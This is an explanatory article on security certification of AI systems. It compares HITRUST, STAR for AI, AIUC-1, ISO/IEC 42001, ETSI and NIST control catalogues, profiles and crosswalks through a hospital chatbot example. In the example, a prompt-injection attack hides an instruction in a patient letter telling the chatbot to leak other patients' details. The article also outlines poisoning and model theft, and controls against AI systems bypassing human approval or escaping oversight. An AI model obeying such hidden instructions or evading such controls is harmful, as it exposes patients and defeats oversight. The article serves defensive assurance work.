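# Certifying AI systems against security control catalogues: profiles, statements of applicability and evidence

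## What it means to certify an AI system's security

In security certification, an independent body checks an organisation or product against a written list of requirements and, if they are met, issues a certificate that others can rely on. Companies have certified ordinary IT security this way for decades. In the past few years, standards bodies, industry groups and private firms have extended the practice to AI, particularly to products that run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots.

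Certification exists because buyers usually can't check an AI system's security themselves. For example, a supplier might sell hospitals a chatbot that runs on another company's language model and searches patient letters to answer questions.

A hospital considering an AI system that handles letters wants to know who can read them and what happens if somebody tampers with one. It has no good way to find out for itself. It can't access the supplier's servers or code, any security staff it has must also check many other vendors, and the supplier doesn't want every customer inspecting its systems. So the hospital asks for a certificate, and the supplier pays an assessor to inspect the system once on behalf of all its customers. Because the supplier is paying, the assessor has a conflict of interest, which much of the certification process exists to make tolerable.

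### Who vouches for what

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that a scheme requires and an assessor can check. For example, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, requires whoever operates an AI system to log system and user actions so that people can investigate incidents. A control catalogue is a numbered list of controls (the logging rule is number 5.4.2-1 in ETSI's).

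Evidence is anything an assessor relies on to judge a control. For logging, the assessor might read the supplier's logging policy, check the setting that turns logging on, and ask for the log entries from a particular day, because the policy alone is weak evidence that the supplier keeps logs.

Certification is an independent body's statement that somebody or something meets specified requirements. People often confuse it with accreditation, in which a recognised authority confirms that the certification body is competent and impartial. BSI, the British standards and certification company, certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page lists three accreditations for that work, from ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in Britain.

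Many of the security documents that a hospital's purchasing department receives come from processes other than certification. In a self-assessment, the supplier fills in a questionnaire about its own controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an American non-profit, keeps a public registry of such questionnaires. Publishing the answers has some value because customers can hold a supplier to account for a false one, but nobody outside the supplier has examined the system.

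A SOC 2 report is written by an accounting firm, which follows the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm examines the supplier's controls against a set of criteria for security and related matters, and gives an opinion. The fuller version, called Type 2, covers a period of months and lists the accountants' tests and the results. Unlike a certificate, a SOC 2 report has no pass mark and can contain a page of failed tests, so the hospital has to read it.

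With an accredited certificate, a certification body supervised by an accreditation body decides whether to grant certification. It issues a page or two identifying the standard and the scope, meaning the systems, sites and activities covered. The hospital gets a clear decision, but almost none of the detail that a SOC 2 report would give. Which is more useful depends largely on whether anyone at the hospital can interpret a long list of test results.

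### What the certificate is about

Knowing who did the checking still leaves open what they checked, and this is probably where buyers go wrong most often.

Suppose an attacker sends the hospital a letter with an instruction hidden in white type on a white background, telling the chatbot to include other patients' details in its next answer. The chatbot retrieves the letter, the language model processes the hidden text along with the rest, and the answer discloses the details. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, text planted in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Assessors can approach the problem in different ways.

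They can examine the organisation. An assessor then checks whether the supplier has identified the risk, made somebody responsible for it, decided on a treatment and later reviewed that decision. The result is a management system certificate, for which the AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001. In principle, the supplier could hold this certificate even if its chatbot fell for the letter trick every time, provided that its process for dealing with such risks was in order.

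An assessor can examine the controls around a particular system, checking, for example, that a chatbot filters incoming text, that its model can reach only the letters it needs, and that logging is on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* similarly distinguishes these controls from the management system. It explains that ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that the management system exists, while the Alliance's own catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, adds AI and cloud security controls that have been implemented and assessed.

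Assessors can instead examine what the system does, for example by attacking the chatbot with doctored letters and counting how often the attack succeeds. AIUC-1 comes closest to this among the better-known schemes. It is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks, often with access to other software. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with the scheme, AIUC runs technical tests for prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and other failures, and an independent assessor then audits the evidence against the standard. BSI also carries out these audits, which cover governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

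The last two are easy to confuse. The AI catalogue of the American certification organisation HITRUST, for instance, requires security evaluations such as red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. An assessor who confirms that this requirement is met has established that the supplier carries out such evaluations, but not how well the chatbot withstood them. A hospital that cares about that should ask for the results.

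### Why an ordinary security certificate isn't enough

The supplier may well already have a general security certificate, most likely against ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management. Most of what that covers also applies to the chatbot, because a chatbot is still software on servers. For this reason, HITRUST offers its AI security certificate only as an addition to one of its general assessments. It argues that nobody can give meaningful assurance about the model while ignoring the application, the cloud service and the data centre underneath.

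But some threats come with the model, and HITRUST concedes that existing frameworks, its own earlier catalogue among them, didn't address these comprehensively. Four matter most here:

- Prompt injection: an attacker's text, arriving in a question or a document, takes over the model's instructions.
- Data poisoning: an attacker slips malicious data into a training set to damage or steer the model's behaviour.
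- Model theft: an attacker copies the model's parameters, or rebuilds an imitation from its answers to a great many queries.
- Extraction of training data: an attacker works out sensitive details of the training data from the model's outputs (one form of this goes by the name of model inversion).

Ordinary controls help with some of this. Restricting access to the file that holds the model's parameters makes it harder to copy, as it would for any other file. Controls such as encryption and passwords help much less with the doctored letter, because the attacker never breaks in. The letter arrives by post or e-mail like any other, and the chatbot has permission to read it.

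Poisoning poses a different problem because, as ETSI observes, developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ETSI therefore relies partly on record-keeping. Developers who train on public data shall document how they obtained it and where it came from, and the documentation should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date. A developer can use this record to find out whether a reported poisoning attack affected its own data, but the record doesn't prevent poisoning. An assessor can therefore fully verify the control and still know very little about whether the model has been poisoned.

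ETSI reminds readers in its standard that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organisation has applied controls. An AI system can therefore have an accurate certificate and still carry more remaining risk than, say, a certified payroll database.

### The main schemes in late 2026

A hospital looking into security certification for an AI system will find about half a dozen documents and schemes. Two of them, the ETSI standard and a set of drafts from the US standards agency NIST, do not lead to a certificate.

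HITRUST is a natural starting point for a health care supplier. Its AI Security Certification draws on up to 44 requirements and addresses 13 threats. Only organisations that provide a deployed AI system can obtain it. In HITRUST's examples, a vendor that summarises customer reviews with OpenAI's GPT-4o qualifies because its software connects to the model, even though it neither trained nor adjusted the model. A job board whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot by hand does not qualify, because it has an AI-enabled process but no AI-enabled system of its own. By that test, the supplier of the hospital chatbot can apply, but the hospital can't apply on its behalf. The developer of the underlying model can't obtain a certificate for the development work, because HITRUST does not certify software that is "built but not installed", but it could obtain one as the provider of the platform that serves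 the model.

The certificate also covers only security. HITRUST tells holders that they will still have to address privacy, ethics and transparency by other means, which leaves a lot uncovered in a hospital.

STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's programme, ranges from a self-assessment to routes that build on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 engagement. A buyer can therefore conclude little from a listing in its registry without checking which kind it is. The Alliance uses the term "Level 1 certification" for a questionnaire that has gone through automated validation "without a third-party audit", which isn't certification in the sense used here.

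AIUC-1 is structured differently from the other schemes, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the attack tests and accredits the auditors, and no outside accreditation body oversees AIUC. The industry still seems willing to take it seriously. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies on its registry with an AIUC-1 certificate may display an AIUC-1 trustmark on their listing.

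The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, is the most settled of the documents without a certificate. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. It sets out 13 principles, covering everything from design to the disposal of old models. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to guide assessors in judging conformity, but Wired-Gov described it in January 2026 as still in development. A supplier's claim to follow EN 304 223 may be true, but it is unverified unless the supplier has hired someone to check it.

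NIST has published less so far. Its project will adapt SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, which are sets of additions and changes to an existing catalogue. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of the previous month instructed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for one of five planned use cases, in January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. The use case that would fit the hospital chatbot, an assistant based on a large language model, is also planned but has no published draft overlay.

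| Scheme or document | Issuer | What it concerns | Who checks | Is there a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | The organisation's management system for AI | Certification bodies such as BSI | Yes |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Controls around an AI service; on one route the management system as well | Nobody outside for a self-assessment; an independent assessor at the higher level | Yes, at the higher level |
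| HITRUST AI Security Certification | HITRUST | Controls around a deployed AI system | External assessors, then HITRUST | Yes, attached to a general HITRUST assessment |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Controls around an AI agent, and its behaviour under attack | AIUC for the tests; audit firms for the controls | Yes |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Baseline security of AI models and systems | Nobody by default | No |
| SP 800-53 overlays | NIST | Controls for five kinds of AI use | Nobody yet | No; early drafts only |

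### What a certificate counts for

The value of a certificate depends mostly on how buyers decide to use it. A hospital can require one in its tender, and a supplier without one then loses the contract. The Cloud Security Alliance promotes its programme for this purpose, as material for choosing vendors and checking up on them afterwards. Standards also create some demand. Under the ETSI standard, an organisation that runs an AI system and works with an outside provider shall carry out due diligence on that provider, and accepting a certificate is an easy way to do part of this.

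Insurance is a more tentative use of certificates. HITRUST describes controls as reducing risk to an acceptable level and cyber insurance as covering what remains. AIUC has the word "underwriting" in its name, which suggests that it expects insurers to use its certificate. An underwriter might well want to see a certificate before setting a price. But a certificate is not an insurance policy, so a hospital that suffers a leak can't claim on it.

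European law is more definite, and less favourable to the schemes in the table than their marketing might suggest. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A provider can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, because the law then presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write it, and the Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard gives no presumption of conformity until that reference is published.

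Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, has taken legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces it as a standard for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, and that the remaining standards are still in development.

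ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully align with the Act's final text, which is why Europe wrote its own. An existing ISO/IEC 42001 system is still useful to a supplier, since BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) points such companies to a mapping between that system and their duties under the Act. However, ISO/IEC 42001 carries no legal presumption of conformity. Neither does EN 304 223, even though ETSI is one of the three organisations whose standards can.

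EN 18286 is a management system standard that corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. At the end of 2026, the only presumption of conformity available from a harmonised standard therefore concerns how the provider runs its organisation. Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be secure against attack, has no harmonised standard yet.

Article 42 offers two ways around that gap. The first has been in the Act from the beginning: a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme counts towards Article 15 if the Official Journal lists the scheme, but none of the schemes in the table qualifies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added the second. Under it, a high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article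 15. The hospital chatbot may not benefit, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

The same Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The legislators gave the missing standards as one of their reasons. Whether the rules apply to the supplier depends on what its chatbot does. If it only finds and quotes letters, it may well fall outside the high-risk class. If it counts as a medical device that needs a third-party assessment, the relevant date is the 2028 one. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only once its design changes significantly, but providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030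 in any case.

In the United States, the closest thing to a legal requirement is SB 315, a law Illinois passed in July 2026. It will require large developers of frontier models (the most capable general models) to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law, which Morrison Foerster discusses in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law of its kind. A firm that sells a chatbot to hospitals is not a frontier developer, but the company whose language model it rents could easily be one. In that case, the model's developer would be audited every year, but no comparable Illinois audit would cover the chatbot itself.

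## How a catalogue of AI security controls is written

Every certificate is based on a control catalogue, which is difficult to write. Its writers start with a threat, such as a patient letter containing a hidden instruction, and must turn it into a requirement that an assessor who has never seen the system can check. "Protect the chatbot against prompt injection" is too vague, because the supplier and the assessor could argue indefinitely about whether the supplier had done it.

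### One requirement, taken apart

HITRUST publishes its AI requirements with much of the working shown, so they make a good specimen. Take the one on identifying threats, number 17.03bAISecOrganizational.4. (The number is less arbitrary than it looks: 17 is the risk management domain in the general framework, and 03b is that framework's entry on performing risk assessments.)

The requirement statement comes first. It says that the organisation must identify AI-specific threats to its deployed system before putting a new model into use, at least every six months after that, and whenever a security incident involves the system. The organisation must also keep a threat register that describes each threat and the part of the system it concerns, such as the training data or the model. The chatbot supplier might list hidden instructions in patient letters as a threat to the letter search.

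HITRUST then breaks the statement into five "evaluative elements", which the assessor judges one by one. Three cover the occasions for identifying threats, and two cover what an entry must contain. A supplier that wrote an adequate register at launch but never reviewed it would satisfy the elements on launch and on the contents of entries, but fail the one on six-monthly reviews. With a single yes-or-no question, the assessor would have to pass or fail the whole statement.

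Suggested procedures for the assessor follow the elements, under five headings. Under "policy", the assessor looks for a rule on each element, and under "procedure", for instructions on how staff carry it out. Under "implemented", the assessor looks for proof that staff followed the instructions, for example by sampling entries in the register. Under "measured", the assessor checks whether the organisation tracks its own performance, such as the percentage of threats it has documented correctly, and under "managed", whether it has a process for dealing with the problems it finds.

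HITRUST wants the assessor to use the suggested sample to confirm that the organisation has identified all AI-specific threats, but entries drawn from a register can only show that those entries are in order. If nobody at the supplier thought of doctored letters, the register will have no entry for them. To catch an omission, the assessor needs an outside list to compare with the register. HITRUST has its own list of 13 threats, but the requirement doesn't oblige the supplier to start from it.

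The page for each requirement also records who is responsible for it by stating whether a supplier can inherit it, which means relying on a provider's assessed controls instead of having its own assessed. A supplier can't inherit the threat register requirement. HITRUST calls it a dual responsibility, meaning that the chatbot supplier and the company behind the language model must each identify threats for themselves. That seems right, since the model's developer can't know that somebody will feed patient letters to its model. Logging is partly inheritable because both companies may have to log their own part of the system.

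A register doesn't stop an attack, so HITRUST then requires threat modelling, in which the organisation works out how exposed it is to each threat, which countermeasures it has and which it still needs. It also requires evaluations, such as red teaming, to find out whether the countermeasures work.

### Where the 44 requirements came from

HITRUST drew its requirements mostly from existing recommendations, comparing the safeguards in 21 outside sources dated no later than 2024. Four came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, four from ISO and IEC, and five from companies, including Google and Databricks. Others came from government bodies such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. HITRUST drew the 13 threats from a separate list of 22 sources, which overlapped considerably with the first. It also interviewed several of the sources' authors on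 its podcast.

It then dropped advice that didn't concern the security of deployed systems and advice for people who only use somebody else's AI. It also dropped general security advice, such as how to stop source code leaking from a badly configured repository, because the underlying general assessment already covers that. The remaining advice became the 44 requirements, of which seven concern access to the AI system and only two concern encryption.

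HITRUST says it compared the sources to limit its own bias and to see which safeguards they commonly recommend, not to cover everything in them. It also cites its sources, so a supplier who thinks a requirement is unreasonable can look up where it came from. For example, the page on the threat register lists the passages on the subject in an OWASP checklist, a British government framework and an ENISA report, as well as three company documents.

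This agreement is decent evidence of what practitioners consider sensible, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because people who write guidance read each other's guidance and some of the companies also sell security products. That doesn't make the 44 requirements wrong, but we can't tell from the number of recommendations how many attacks a safeguard would stop.

HITRUST's threat list doesn't fully match its requirements on model theft. For each threat, the list shows which kinds of model it applies to and whether the defence comes before or after deployment. Prompt injection, for example, applies only to generative models and is defended against after deployment, while the defence against data poisoning comes before. The list marks model theft as a threat to predictive and rule-based models but not to generative ones, yet HITRUST adds requirements to prevent theft when a generative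 model's parameters are confidential. A supplier that copied the list into its threat register would therefore omit the theft of generative models.

### Three other designs

The Cloud Security Alliance built its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) on its older catalogue for cloud services. The matrix had 243 control objectives (the Alliance's term for controls) in 18 domains when it came out in July 2025. Version 1.1 has 247, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), an announcement by one of the Alliance's research analysts. It includes the whole cloud catalogue, which has 207 controls according to the Alliance's *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*, so only about 40 are additions for AI. The one wholly new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls. The controls carried over from the cloud catalogue mostly cover data centres, staff and backups, and the chatbot supplier needs them anyway.

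The matrix is distinctive in how it treats the supply chain. Each control has an owner, and the Alliance publishes separate guidance for five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. In the hospital example, the company behind the language model is the model provider, the chatbot supplier is the application provider and the hospital is the customer, so the three can find different instructions for the same control.

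ETSI arranges EN 304 223 by the stages of a system's life, from design and development through deployment and maintenance to end of life. The standard's 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions, 57 of which fall under design and development and only two under end of life. Most provisions specify who has to act, such as the developer or the system operator, and one company can be both.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard has 49 provisions that contain "shall" and 23 that contain only "should". For instance, system operators "shall" log system and user actions but "should" analyse the logs. A chatbot supplier could therefore conform without analysing any of the logs it keeps. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and running new security tests after a major update.

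NIST is writing overlays for SP 800-53 rather than a new catalogue. For example, in the outline for predictive AI that it published in January, NIST (2026) matches each attack in its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to existing controls. It assumes that the organisation already has the set of controls that NIST prescribes for systems of moderate impact, and then adapts the relevant controls to two uses, predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants.

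Eleven controls in the outline have worked entries. Each entry gives the stage of the model's life the control applies to, the assumptions behind it, the adaptation and the numbers of the attacks it addresses. Six of the eleven aren't in the moderate set, so an organisation relying on that set alone would miss them. But NIST didn't change the requirement itself in any of the eleven. Ten entries only add discussion. The entry on vulnerability scanning also fills in a blank for how often to scan: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and otherwise at intervals the organisation chooses.

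Almost fifty more controls appear in the outline by name only. NIST planned to publish full drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year (April to June 2026). Neither draft was on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, when NIST updated it for the renaming in October. NIST did not change the older documents, so the outline still has "AI" in its title.

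The number of controls is a poor basis for comparing the size of these catalogues, because a single control can cover more in one catalogue than in another. One HITRUST requirement, on backups, has eight elements, each of which another author might have made a separate control.

### Input filtering in four wordings

The differences are easier to see in a single safeguard. The chatbot supplier could defend against the doctored letter by filtering text before it reaches the model, and all four catalogues address such filtering. The wording from the AI Controls Matrix appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

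| Catalogue and number | What it requires | Does it cover the hidden text in a letter? |
|---|---|---|
| HITRUST, 07.10bAISecSystem.1 | The system "actively filters user inputs" of any kind or source, attachments included, before the model processes them | Probably, if a retrieved letter counts as a user input |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AIS-09 | Validate, filter, modify or block input "as necessary", in line with the organisation's policies and the law | Yes, unless the organisation's policies exempt letters |
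| ETSI, 5.2.1-4.1 | Apply "checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" when designing the model, depending on access to them | In principle, but how far is unclear |
| NIST, SI-10 | Existing control on input validation, proposed for the predictive AI overlay | Unknown, because the outline has no AI-specific text for it |

HITRUST's wording is the most definite, but even there "user inputs" is ambiguous. If a nurse asks a chatbot a question and it retrieves a patient's letter, the patient is arguably not a user, so the letter may not count as user input. HITRUST mostly addresses this with a separate requirement to check the data that a system retrieves for its prompts and to remove suspicious entries. An assessor who looked only at the filter on the nurse's questions could easily miss the retrieved letter, which is the route an attacker would take.

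The table doesn't specify how well the filter has to work. HITRUST suggests that the assessor review the configuration to confirm that filtering takes place, but a filter that caught one doctored letter in ten would pass that review. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for auditing model providers goes further. It calls for regular red teaming against attacks in several languages and media, and for metrics on how effective the controls are, but it sets no figure that the provider has to reach.

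### Precise or lasting

Precise wording makes a logging control easier to assess. HITRUST requires the system to log the exact input and output, the date and time, the user account, where the request came from and the version of the model. The assessor can open a log entry and look for these six items. ETSI requires logs of "system and user actions" that support compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. If the chatbot showed a nurse another patient's details, a log kept under ETSI's wording might record that she asked a question at 10:42 but not what the chatbot answered. An assessor could reasonably object that such a log is no use for investigating the incident, which is one of ETSI's stated purposes, but the supplier could dispute this.

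However, an exact record of inputs and outputs puts patients' details into the log, which then needs protecting too. HITRUST requires the organisation to protect and sanitise its logs under its own policy, which is somewhat in tension with keeping the exact text. Precise wording also becomes outdated as systems change. The six items suit a chatbot that answers questions. If the supplier later lets the model book appointments, the log will contain what the model produced but not necessarily what the booking software then did with it. Until someone notices this and rewrites the requirement, a supplier can comply fully and still lack the record it would need most.

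AIS-11 in the AI Controls Matrix is at the other extreme. Its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." This requirement will probably still apply in twenty years, but it is easy to satisfy on paper by drawing a boundary in a document. The Cloud Security Alliance supplies the missing detail in its auditing guidelines. For a model provider, the auditor should find out whether the model can plan actions or call other software, inspect its built-in guardrails and read its documented limits. This arrangement is sensible because the Alliance can revise the guidelines without changing the control. However, the Alliance also tells auditors to use their professional judgement and adapt the procedures to current practice, so two auditors may reasonably expect different things of the same supplier.

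References to the organisation's own policies cause a similar problem. Under AIS-09, a supplier filters input according to its own policies, so a supplier with undemanding policies has less to do. Precise wording makes a requirement clear, but people can still meet it on paper without taking it seriously. For example, a team that meets every six months and records the meeting has the date that HITRUST requires, even if it changes nothing in its threat register.

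### What a crosswalk can carry over

A supplier that sells to many hospitals may have to meet the requirements of several catalogues. A crosswalk matches the entries of one catalogue to those of another. For example, HITRUST matches its logging requirement to the control on event logs in ISO/IEC 42001, so the supplier can probably show the same log extracts to both assessors.

The AI Controls Matrix comes with crosswalks to several frameworks. For each of the 247 controls, the Alliance judged whether the other framework covers it fully ("no gap"), partly or not at all ("full gap"). Bregkou gives these totals:

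| Other framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | The Alliance's rating of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German government catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

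These figures show how much of the matrix the other framework covers, not how much of the other framework a company addresses by implementing the matrix. The count leaves out any duty in the AI Act that has no counterpart among the 247 controls. A supplier that wants to know how much of the Act the matrix covers would need a mapping that starts from the Act's duties.

The ratings also depend on judgement. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the AI Act but a higher rating. Bregkou explains that 97 of its 104 gaps concern subjects such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. That is a fair reason for the gaps, but an AIUC-1 certificate alone gives no evidence that a supplier meets those 97 controls. The other seven include a control against prompt injection, AIS-15, which is surprising because AIUC-1 tests agents for exactly that weakness.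 Presumably AIUC-1 tests whether an attack succeeds, while AIS-15 requires a particular defence, and whoever compiles a crosswalk has to record that as either a match or a gap.

Two crosswalks to the same standard can look very different. The Alliance found at least a partial counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for 242 of its 247 controls. HITRUST lists counterparts there for only 12 of its 44 requirements, and input filtering isn't one of them. Some of the difference comes from the contents of the two catalogues, but the Alliance also seems to have accepted looser matches, since HITRUST notes that the standard intentionally doesn't cover cybersecurity in depth. HITRUST's crosswalk has a flaw too, because it gives clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 two different titles, one of which seems to come from another ISO standard, on the governance of AI. People make these tables by hand, and a supplier should check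 a match before relying on it.

Even a careful match means only that two controls deal with the same subject. The logging rules from HITRUST and ETSI would surely share a row in any crosswalk, but neither covers everything in the other. HITRUST's is stricter about what each log entry must contain, while ETSI's "system and user actions" could include an administrator switching off the filter, which isn't an input to the model or an output from it. HITRUST warns that its requirements "may not fully cover" what they match in ISO/IEC 42001. It also labels many of its matches to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, as a "subset", because HITRUST's requirements deal only with security. So when a supplier claims in a brochure that its controls "map to" the AI Act, the hospital learns which topics overlap, but not whether the supplier complies.

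### Controls for loss of oversight

Most of these controls guard against outside attackers or ordinary carelessness. The Cloud Security Alliance is now trying to write controls for AI systems that escape human oversight and cause large-scale damage. Its Catastrophic Risk Annex will extend the AI Controls Matrix. According to the project's page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the project began in June 2026 and should finish in December 2027, with the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving as its founding benefactor.

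The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the plan from April, describes many existing controls as "too abstract to validate", and this description fits AIS-11. It proposes families of controls on limits to autonomy, the tools a system may use and containment. Evidence would include logs from running systems and the results of red teaming and incident drills. Its examples of what an assessor might test are whether a kill switch works under pressure and whether anyone or anything can bypass a human's approval.

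These examples differ a lot in how hard they are to test. A kill switch is fairly close to an ordinary control, since an assessor can have somebody press it during a drill and time how long the system takes to stop. Showing that nothing can bypass human approval is harder. An assessor can report that fifty bypass attempts failed, but the claim covers every possible attempt, including ones that a more capable system might find later. Detecting "emergent behavior", which is also on the list, is harder still to test, because the assessor would have to stage behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A workable control would probably have to cover less, such as a fixed set of bypass attempts that the Alliance updates every few months, and it would then become outdated in the same way as HITRUST's log fields.

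No draft of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls seems to have come out by early December 2026. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) noted in April that the announcement included no specific control text. The plan then was to have auditable wording by September 2026 and test protocols by the end of the year. In its press release of 5 August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still described the controls as something to be developed, and the project page allows for drafting to run into 2027. A group of experts from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is working on them. The Alliance intends to try the controls in pilot audits of real systems in 2027, which should show whether assessors can use the wording.

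## How controls are bundled into profiles and tiers

Few suppliers have to meet every control in a catalogue. Most schemes group the controls that suit one kind of system, role or organisation into a profile. Many schemes also have tiers, which are steps on a scale, such as "Level 2".

A hospital could easily come across three schemes that each define Level 2 differently. In OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a Level 2 system has to meet more requirements than a Level 1 system. In STAR for AI, Level 2 means that somebody outside the supplier has done some of the checking. On a scale from RAND, an American research institute, an AI developer at Security Level 2 should be able to stop a lone professional hacker from stealing its model.

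A higher level can mean more controls, stricter checking or a stronger assumed attacker, and these don't have to rise together. For example, a supplier could meet two hundred controls that nobody has checked, or have a skilled assessor confirm only a few.

### What HITRUST selects for the chatbot

HITRUST selects a supplier's AI requirements by the type of model and then by the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Every AI system gets 27 base requirements, and a rule-based system, which follows if-then rules that people wrote, gets no others. A predictive model gets nine more, for a total of 36, and a generative model gets those 36 plus another five, for a total of 41.

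HITRUST then asks whether confidential or regulated data went into the model's training, its tuning or its prompts, and whether the model's architecture and parameters are confidential to the organisation. A "yes" can add requirements on encryption, on keeping data to a minimum and on making the model more robust. HITRUST gives these totals:

| Type of model | "No" to both questions | Sensitive data only | Confidential model only | "Yes" to both |
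|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Predictive | 36 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Generative | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 |

For a generative model, sensitive data adds three requirements and a confidential model adds two, but a supplier with both has 44 requirements rather than 46. The two are presumably among the three, since they cover the same subjects. HITRUST says that sensitive data adds three requirements, but its total for a predictive model rises by only two. HITRUST's assessment software selects the requirements based on the supplier's answers.

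The hospital chatbot runs on a generative model. The answer to HITRUST's question on sensitive data is "yes", even though the supplier never trained the model on patient letters, because the chatbot retrieves letters and puts them into the model's prompts. The question expressly covers this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation. The question about confidentiality is harder, because the model's parameters are a secret of the company that built it, and the supplier may never have seen them. With a "yes" on sensitive data, the total is 44 whichever way the supplier answers the confidentiality question.

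The supplier adds these requirements to one of HITRUST's three general assessments: the e1, which has 44 requirements, the i1, which has 182, or the r2, whose length depends on the organisation's circumstances. (It is a coincidence that the e1 and the longest AI list both have 44.) The chatbot's totals are therefore:

- on the e1, 44 + 44 = 88 requirements
- on the i1, 182 + 44 = 226 requirements

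The AI part is the same in both. A supplier that chooses the i1 takes on 138 more requirements for ordinary security, which a hospital may well care about more than anything specific to AI.

A supplier with several models in the same assessment ticks every model type that applies and answers each question for the most sensitive case. If the chatbot supplier added a small predictive model that sorts incoming letters by urgency, it would still have 44 AI requirements, because the generative list already includes every requirement on the predictive list.

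The r2 differs from the e1 and i1 in how requirements are checked as well as in how many there are. In its advisory on the AI assessment, HITRUST calls the AI part ai1 when it accompanies an e1 or i1, and ai2 when it accompanies an r2. The ai1 certificate lasts one year. The ai2 certificate lasts two years, with an interim assessment by the first anniversary that includes a sample of the AI requirements. An e1 or i1, unlike an r2, also lets the supplier leave out requirements that an outside provider performs for it (a "carve-out"). If a certified chatbot runs on a rented language model, then, only an r2 would guarantee that the assessment had dealt with the model provider's part.

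The ai2 is no easier to earn than the ai1, although the supplier needs an average score of at least 62 on its AI requirements for an ai2 and at least 83 for an ai1. For the ai2, an r2 assessor also scores written policies, procedures and the organisation's own measurements, and most organisations do worse on these than on the safeguard itself.

In both cases, the AI certificate depends on the general certificate. A supplier that passes the AI part but fails the e1 gets a report on its AI controls and no certificate. If it passes the e1 but fails the AI part, it keeps the e1 certificate. So a hospital that sees a HITRUST certificate from an AI company shouldn't assume it covers the AI.

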